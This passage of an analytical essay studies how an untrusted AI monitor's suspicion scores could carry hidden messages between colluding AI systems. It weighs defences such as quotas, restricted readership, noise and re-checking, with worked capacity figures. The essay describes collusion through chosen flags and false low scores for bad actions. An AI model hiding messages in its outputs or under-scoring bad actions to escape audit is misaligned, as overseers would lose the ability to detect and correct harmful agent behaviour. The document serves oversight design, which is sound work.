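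More levels would not have solved this problem, because ranking by a probability with ten decimal places would still put the $500 return first. OpenAI's severity levels and Anthropic's priority score try to include harm as well as likelihood. This is difficult because the harm from a leaked document, unlike a tax shortfall, isn't measured in dollars. A moderate alert might mean a certain but minor breach or a small chance of a disastrous one, and reviewers would want to treat these differently.

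### Random audits and what examiners miss

The IRS also audits some taxpayers at random, for the same reason that OpenAI passes on its 5%. Its National Research Program picks returns at random within groups, taking more from the groups the IRS most needs to understand, and then weights the results to match the whole population. The IRS uses the results to update its scoring formulas and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The program started with about 46,000 returns for tax year 2001. The previous large set of random audits covered tax year 1988, so the formulas relied on ageing evidence for years.

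In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues showed that even random audits can understate evasion, because examiners can report only what they find. They compared random audits with other enforcement data and found that the audits missed most of the evasion that went through offshore accounts and privately held businesses. After correcting for this, they estimated that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their true income, and that 6 percentage points of this was sophisticated evasion that random audits had not detected.

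OpenAI's sample has the same weakness to a greater degree, because an AI reviewer examines it first. A more capable reviewer should help. OpenAI reported that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol, its stronger model, caught significantly more cases than those based on two smaller versions. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had written the monitoring prompt to suit Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI gave no numerical detection rates.

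### Effects that nobody has measured in practice

No published figures found so far isolate the effect of the number of score levels in a working system. OpenAI changed the monitor, the layers and the coverage between March and October 2026. The tax studies changed what the score predicted. Zhang and colleagues' catch rates are for one threshold and do not compare a priority score with a verdict alone. A company that stores fine scores could measure part of the effect with fairly little work by rounding them to two, four or ten levels afterwards and counting how many confirmed cases would still have reached reviewers. It would need enough confirmed cases, including some from a random sample, and it would have to rerun the monitor with a shorter scale to learn whether that changes how it rates cases.

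No published figures measure the covert use of scores. The small number of alerts at OpenAI is not evidence for or against it, though an enforced cap on alerts would limit hidden messages. If a separate program had allowed at most 1,000 alerts in 20 million trajectories, a colluding monitor could still have sent about 15,700 bits, or 16 bits per alert, by choosing which trajectories to flag. Without the cap, 20 million verdicts could carry 20 million bits. The cap would cut the capacity more than a thousandfold without changing the number of score levels, but it would also suppress real alerts in a month when the agents behaved unusually badly.

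## Ways to rank finely while revealing little

The auditors in the example need a list of 200 actions, while a monitor that scores every action from 0 to 100 can send up to 66,600 bits a day. Overseers don't have to pass on everything the monitor produces. They can restrict who reads the scores, fix how many actions get flagged, compare scores with a trusted value, add noise or delay, or use a few score levels placed near the point where the audits run out. On an ordinary day, some of these designs don't reduce what the auditors catch, while others reduce it by half or more.

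### Restricting who reads the scores

Under restricted readership, the monitor's fine scores go only to a short sorting program. The program rejects anything except a whole number from 0 to 100 for each action. It then sorts the actions, gives the auditors the top 200 and deletes the scores. It breaks ties at random, because sorting tied actions by when their scores arrived would let the monitor influence their order through timing. The auditors catch about 9.4 of the 20 bad actions, as they would with the full ranking. Other AI systems learn at most which actions people audited.

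The hard part is keeping the scores from everything else. Someone investigating an incident months later may give the score log to an AI assistant, perhaps a copy of the monitor. A second monitor gets the scores directly if it receives them as evidence. Training a model to predict past scores, or rewarding it according to them, makes its behaviour depend on them, so it can pick up a pattern in the scores without access to the log. OpenAI's policy of leaving an agent's reward unchanged after a flag closes one such path.

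Overseers still need some record of past scores to notice drift. They could keep only a daily count of how many actions got each score. Because 10,000 actions can be divided among 101 scores in many ways, the counts could carry about 805 bits, but that is only slightly more than 1% of what the individual scores could carry.

The case for removing readers altogether is strongest when a secret is so short that one bit can reveal it. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many applications should not tolerate even a slow covert channel, and called for changes to how secure systems are built. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes one such change, giving each security level its own portion of memory so that programs at different levels have fewer shared resources to signal through.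 The guide, written for a US government security centre, excludes channels that only trusted administrators could use, because administrators have easier ways to disclose secrets. The same reasoning applies to auditors who see fine scores, except that an auditor who pastes them into a chatbot could pass on a message without knowing it.

An audit may also pass information to the monitored model, for example when people stop its work. Suppose the model receives only the list of actions people stopped, and they stop at most ten of its 10,000 actions a day. That list can carry about 111 bits, too few to reveal a 256-bit encryption key in one day but enough to do so in three. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes a 2026 design for checking what AI agents send out. The design keeps a running total of how much information could have leaked,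 to limit leaks even through encodings nobody has identified. Overseers could keep such a total for each reader and replace any key before the total reaches the key's length.

### Fixing the number of flags

Suppose other systems can see the whole audit list. If exactly 200 of the 10,000 actions must be on it, the monitor can send a message only through its choice of actions. There are 10,000 possibilities for the first action, 9,999 for the second, and so on down to 9,801 for the last. Multiplying these numbers gives about 2^2,655 ordered lists. Each set of 200 actions appears once for every order it could be in, and 200 actions have about 2^1,245 orders. Dividing gives the number of possible selections:

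10,000! / (200! × 9,800!) ≈ 2^1,409.

The selection therefore carries at most about 1,409 bits. Unrestricted verdicts could carry 10,000 bits, and scores from 0 to 100 could carry 47 times as much as the selection. A cap of 200 flags works almost as well as an exact quota, because allowing shorter lists adds only 0.03 bits.

This limit also holds if the monitored model changes its behaviour after each audit it notices. Mestel proves that when the two sides' actions fully determine a system's outputs, a reader can learn at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs it could see under its best strategy. The monitored model can't increase the number of possible audit lists, whatever it does.

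If auditors want the most urgent cases first, they can receive the 200 actions in order, which raises the limit to the 2,655 bits calculated above. Ordering all 10,000 actions would allow about 118,000 bits, more than scores from 0 to 100, which leave many actions tied. Nearly all of the extra capacity would come from ordering actions that nobody will audit.

Quotas also work when the audit budget may change. The sorting program could divide the actions into a top group of 100, a second group of 100, a third of 200 and a remainder of 9,600. Auditors would then do as well as with the full ranking whether they had time for 100, 200 or 400 audits. The four groups could carry about 3,009 bits, less than a third of the capacity of unrestricted verdicts and about a seventh of what four levels could carry without quotas.

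Overseers could avoid waiting for the day to end by taking the top 10 actions from every 500. In the example, this lowers the average number of bad actions caught only from 9.4 to 9.3, and the capacity to about 1,355 bits. The loss is this small if bad actions are spread through the day, but if all 20 came in one batch of 500, the auditors could catch at most 10.

### Checking scores against a trusted value

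Overseers could also require the monitor's score to stay close to a value that a trusted check can reproduce. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and may differ from that value by at most 5 points. If the check gives 62, the monitor may report any whole number from 57 to 67. A choice among these 11 values can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, of a hidden message. If a program then rounds every score to the nearest ten, only 60 and 70 remain, and the limit falls to 1 bit. Rounded scores can still take 11 values across the whole scale, but the trusted check mostly determines which one is reported.

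*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a similar count to limit how fast someone could smuggle data out of a server in a model's replies. Its check reruns the model and flags any reply that is too surprising, so the hidden data in an unflagged reply is at most the logarithm of the number of replies that would pass. This kind of rerun can also show that a score came from the approved monitor. But if that monitor is colluding, the rerun will reproduce its dishonest score.

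The trusted value therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a simple rule, a weaker but trusted model, or a person. A rule can confirm that a program deleted a log file or sent a document outside the company. No such check exists for subtle flaws that only the most capable monitor can find, and finding those flaws is the main reason to use an untrusted monitor. If a simple check could reproduce every score, overseers would not need the monitor.

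Re-checking is most useful when the check is good but too slow to run on everything. If people re-score a random 2% of actions, a monitor that breaks the 5-point rule on 100 actions has about a 13% chance of going undetected. The tolerance also has to exceed the monitor's ordinary variation between runs, or honest scores will fail the check.

This design works best when a task has one right answer. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that read incident records and told a receiver which of 16 routes each incident should take. They replaced every message with a standard form of the route it named. The receiver's decisions stayed the same, and the messages could reveal at most 0.028 bits about an unrelated yes-or-no fact in the record, even if the sender and receiver shared a secret key. This limit is twice the routing error rate,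 because once the wording is standardized, the sender can signal only by naming a wrong route. A suspicion score has no single right value, so a monitor has more freedom to signal through the score it chooses.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, makes the same point about agents that plan tasks. If a check accepts n equally valid plans, an agent's choice among them can carry log₂ n bits of information unless a fixed rule makes the choice. Requiring a proof for every message was also slow, with a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. At that rate, checking 10,000 actions one after another would take more than three days. When Tailor required proofs for only a sample of turns, the rest took 0.327 milliseconds each.

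Rounding scores to the nearest ten means auditors catch fewer bad actions. Suppose 0 on the scale stands for an internal score of −4 and 100 for a score of 6, a range that covers nearly every action in the example. Auditors then catch 7.8 instead of 9.4, because the audit cutoff falls near the middle of a step. They could avoid most of the loss by moving the step boundaries, as long as they accounted for the effect on the number of permitted values.

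### Adding noise and delay

Computer-security engineers have long used noise and delay against covert channels they could not remove. In the early 1990s, the US Naval Research Laboratory needed to send messages from a less secret computer system to a more secret one. The sender had to know that each message had arrived, but the timing of the acknowledgements could leak secrets back. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) proposed putting a trusted device, the NRL Pump, between the two systems. The pump stores incoming messages and sends the acknowledgements itself. It adds random delays whose average follows the receiver's recent response times, so one slow response has little effect on what the sender sees.

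Kang and Moskowitz estimated that a Pump with room for n messages has less than 1/n of the covert capacity of an ordinary connection and loses almost no speed when nobody is abusing it. The estimate rests partly on their judgement about which abuses would work best. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump* that the laboratory later built the device.

Hu (1992) took a more general approach called fuzzy time, which adds irregularity to every clock a program can use. A program that can't measure time accurately has trouble reading a message in the timing of events. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* cites Hu as reporting that this cut one channel from over 1,000 bits per second to under ten, while using only 5–6% of the processor's time. But the lower figure came from a test program, and Gray points out that such a test gives only a minimum for what a channel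 can carry. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

Hu also noticed that using more kinds of signal increases a channel's capacity only logarithmically, while slowing the clock reduces it proportionally. Likewise, halving the number of scores a reader can see halves the capacity, but halving the number of levels removes only one bit per score. Restricted readership and quotas can therefore limit hidden communication more than a shorter scale can.

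Delay makes a monitor less useful, but noise does more harm because it changes the ranking itself. If a program releases the audit list at fixed times, the timing can't carry a message, and auditors lose only the chance to act sooner. Noise also has to be unpredictable and come from outside the monitor, since a monitor that chose its own noise could hide a message in it. Gray warns that fuzzy time loses much of its effect if someone can predict the random numbers or work them out afterwards.

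Differential privacy gives an exact way to describe the protection that noise provides. It is a rule for publishing statistics about people, and it requires that changing one person's record changes the probability of any published answer by at most a factor of e^ε. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that if the record has v equally likely values, the answer leaks at most

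log₂ ( v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

bits about it, by the one-guess measure. The yes-or-no verdict with a 10% chance of being flipped fits this rule. A "yes" is nine times as likely when the monitor meant "yes" as when it meant "no", so e^ε is 9, v is 2, and the formula gives the same 0.85 bits as before.

Alvim and colleagues also give an upper limit on how useful a noisy answer can be. In their example, a query on a database of votes returns which of six cities a candidate did best in, with e^ε set to 2. Even with the best permitted noise, the answer is right only two times in seven. With ε at zero, the answer would leak nothing but would be no better than a guess. Noise that favours values close to the true one can do better when a near miss is almost as good as the right answer, which is often true of a ranking.

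Even so, noise near the audit cutoff makes audits much less effective, because harmless actions vastly outnumber bad ones there. If a program flipped 10% of the verdicts in the example at random, about 980 unflagged actions would become flagged. Auditors choosing 200 of the resulting 1,160 flags would catch 1.6 bad actions instead of 9.4. Yet the capacity of each verdict would fall only from 1 bit to 0.85.

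Adding normally distributed noise to fine scores does less damage. If the permitted scores span a range R and the noise has standard deviation s, the min-capacity formula gives log₂(1 + R/(s√(2π))) bits. The table uses scores from −4 to 6, so R is 10.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Bits per score, at most | Bad actions caught in 200 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.08 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 7.8 |
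| 1 | 2.32 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.4 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 limits hidden communication as much as a five-level scale does, but it makes the auditors miss almost half of what they would otherwise catch. Five well-placed levels would not reduce their catch on an ordinary day.

Gray proposed an alternative to fuzzy time that switches at random between normal operation and a mode in which the channel carries nothing. The channel's capacity falls almost in proportion to the time spent in the closed mode, so the tradeoff is easy to calculate. Overseers could copy this by replacing the monitor's list with a random one on a randomly chosen half of days. But the average catch would also fall by almost half, to 4.9, while a quota removes far more capacity without reducing the catch.

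### What a second bit buys

A short scale is the simplest method. The benefit of a second or third bit per action depends on how far the day departs from the plan. The table compares a verdict that flags the top 2% of actions with a four-level score divided at the top 1%, 2% and 4%. The eight-level score adds boundaries at 0.25%, 0.5%, 8% and 16%. All thresholds are fixed scores chosen for the example day.

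| Situation | Verdict (1 bit) | Four levels (2 bits) | Eight levels (3 bits) | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 audits, as planned | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 50 audits | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 audits | 4.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 400 audits | 9.6 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 200 audits after all scores rise by 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 200 audits after all scores fall by 0.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

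When the audit budget and scores match the plan, a second bit doesn't help auditors catch more bad actions. When the budget halves or doubles, or the scores drift, it helps them catch between 2.1 and 2.5 more a day. A third bit helps mainly when the scores drift or the budget is very small. Each extra bit per action adds 10,000 bits a day to the capacity for hidden communication.

The quotas for four groups give overseers most of this protection at 3,009 bits a day. Under quotas, the group boundaries follow the day's ranking, so a uniform rise or fall in the scores doesn't change the catch.

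### Trusted software, stable traffic and false low scores

These designs require overseers to trust a sorting program or assume that tomorrow's work will resemble today's, so a critic could object that they only move the problem. Kang and Moskowitz say that their Pump must be trusted too. But a sorting program is short enough to read in full, and overseers can limit what a fault in it would expose. If the monitor gives the program only four well-placed levels, a fault that releases every score exposes at most 20,000 bits instead of 66,600, and the catch on an ordinary day stays the same.

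When scores drift, fixed levels lose accuracy, as the table shows, but a quota adapts. A quota always flags the same number of actions, but auditors would still notice a large rise in bad ones. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were bad instead of 20, about 44 of the 200 audits would find a bad action instead of nine or ten. The other 56 bad actions would go unaudited, and a quota can't add audits to catch them.

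The most serious failure is still a monitor that gives bad actions low scores, because restricted readership, quotas, noise and short scales don't prevent it. Re-checking helps a little by requiring scores to stay within 5 points of a trusted value, but on the scale above, lowering every bad action's score by 5 points would still reduce the catch from 9.4 to 5.7.

Overseers therefore need a separate test for false low scores. Reserving 20 of the 200 audits for random actions lowers the number of bad actions normally caught only from 9.4 to 9.1, but if the monitor gave every bad action a low score, those 20 audits would find one only about every 25 days. Overseers can detect false low scores much sooner by planting actions they know are bad, provided the monitor can't tell them from real ones.

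The table below compares the designs. The bit figures are for a colluding monitor and a reader who sees everything the design releases, while the catch figures are for an honest monitor on the planned day.

| Design | Most bits in a day | Bad actions caught in 200 audits | What can defeat it, besides false low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 100, open to all | 66,600 | 9.4 | Any reader who knows the code |
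| Restricted readership, audits unnoticed | 0 | 9.4 | A stray log, a later monitor or training on the scores |
| Restricted readership, up to ten stopped actions noticed | 111 | 9.4 | The same, and totals that build up over days |
| Quota of 200, list visible | 1,409 | 9.4 | A burst of bad actions; a one-bit secret |
| Quotas for four groups, visible | 3,009 | 9.4 | The same |
| Re-checking within 5 points, rounded to the nearest ten | 10,000 beyond the trusted values | 7.8 | Actions that no trusted check can score |
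| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 23,200 | 5.2 | Predictable noise |
| Verdict at the budget line | 10,000 | 9.4 | Drift or a changed budget |
| Four levels near the budget line | 20,000 | 9.4 | Larger drift or a very small budget |
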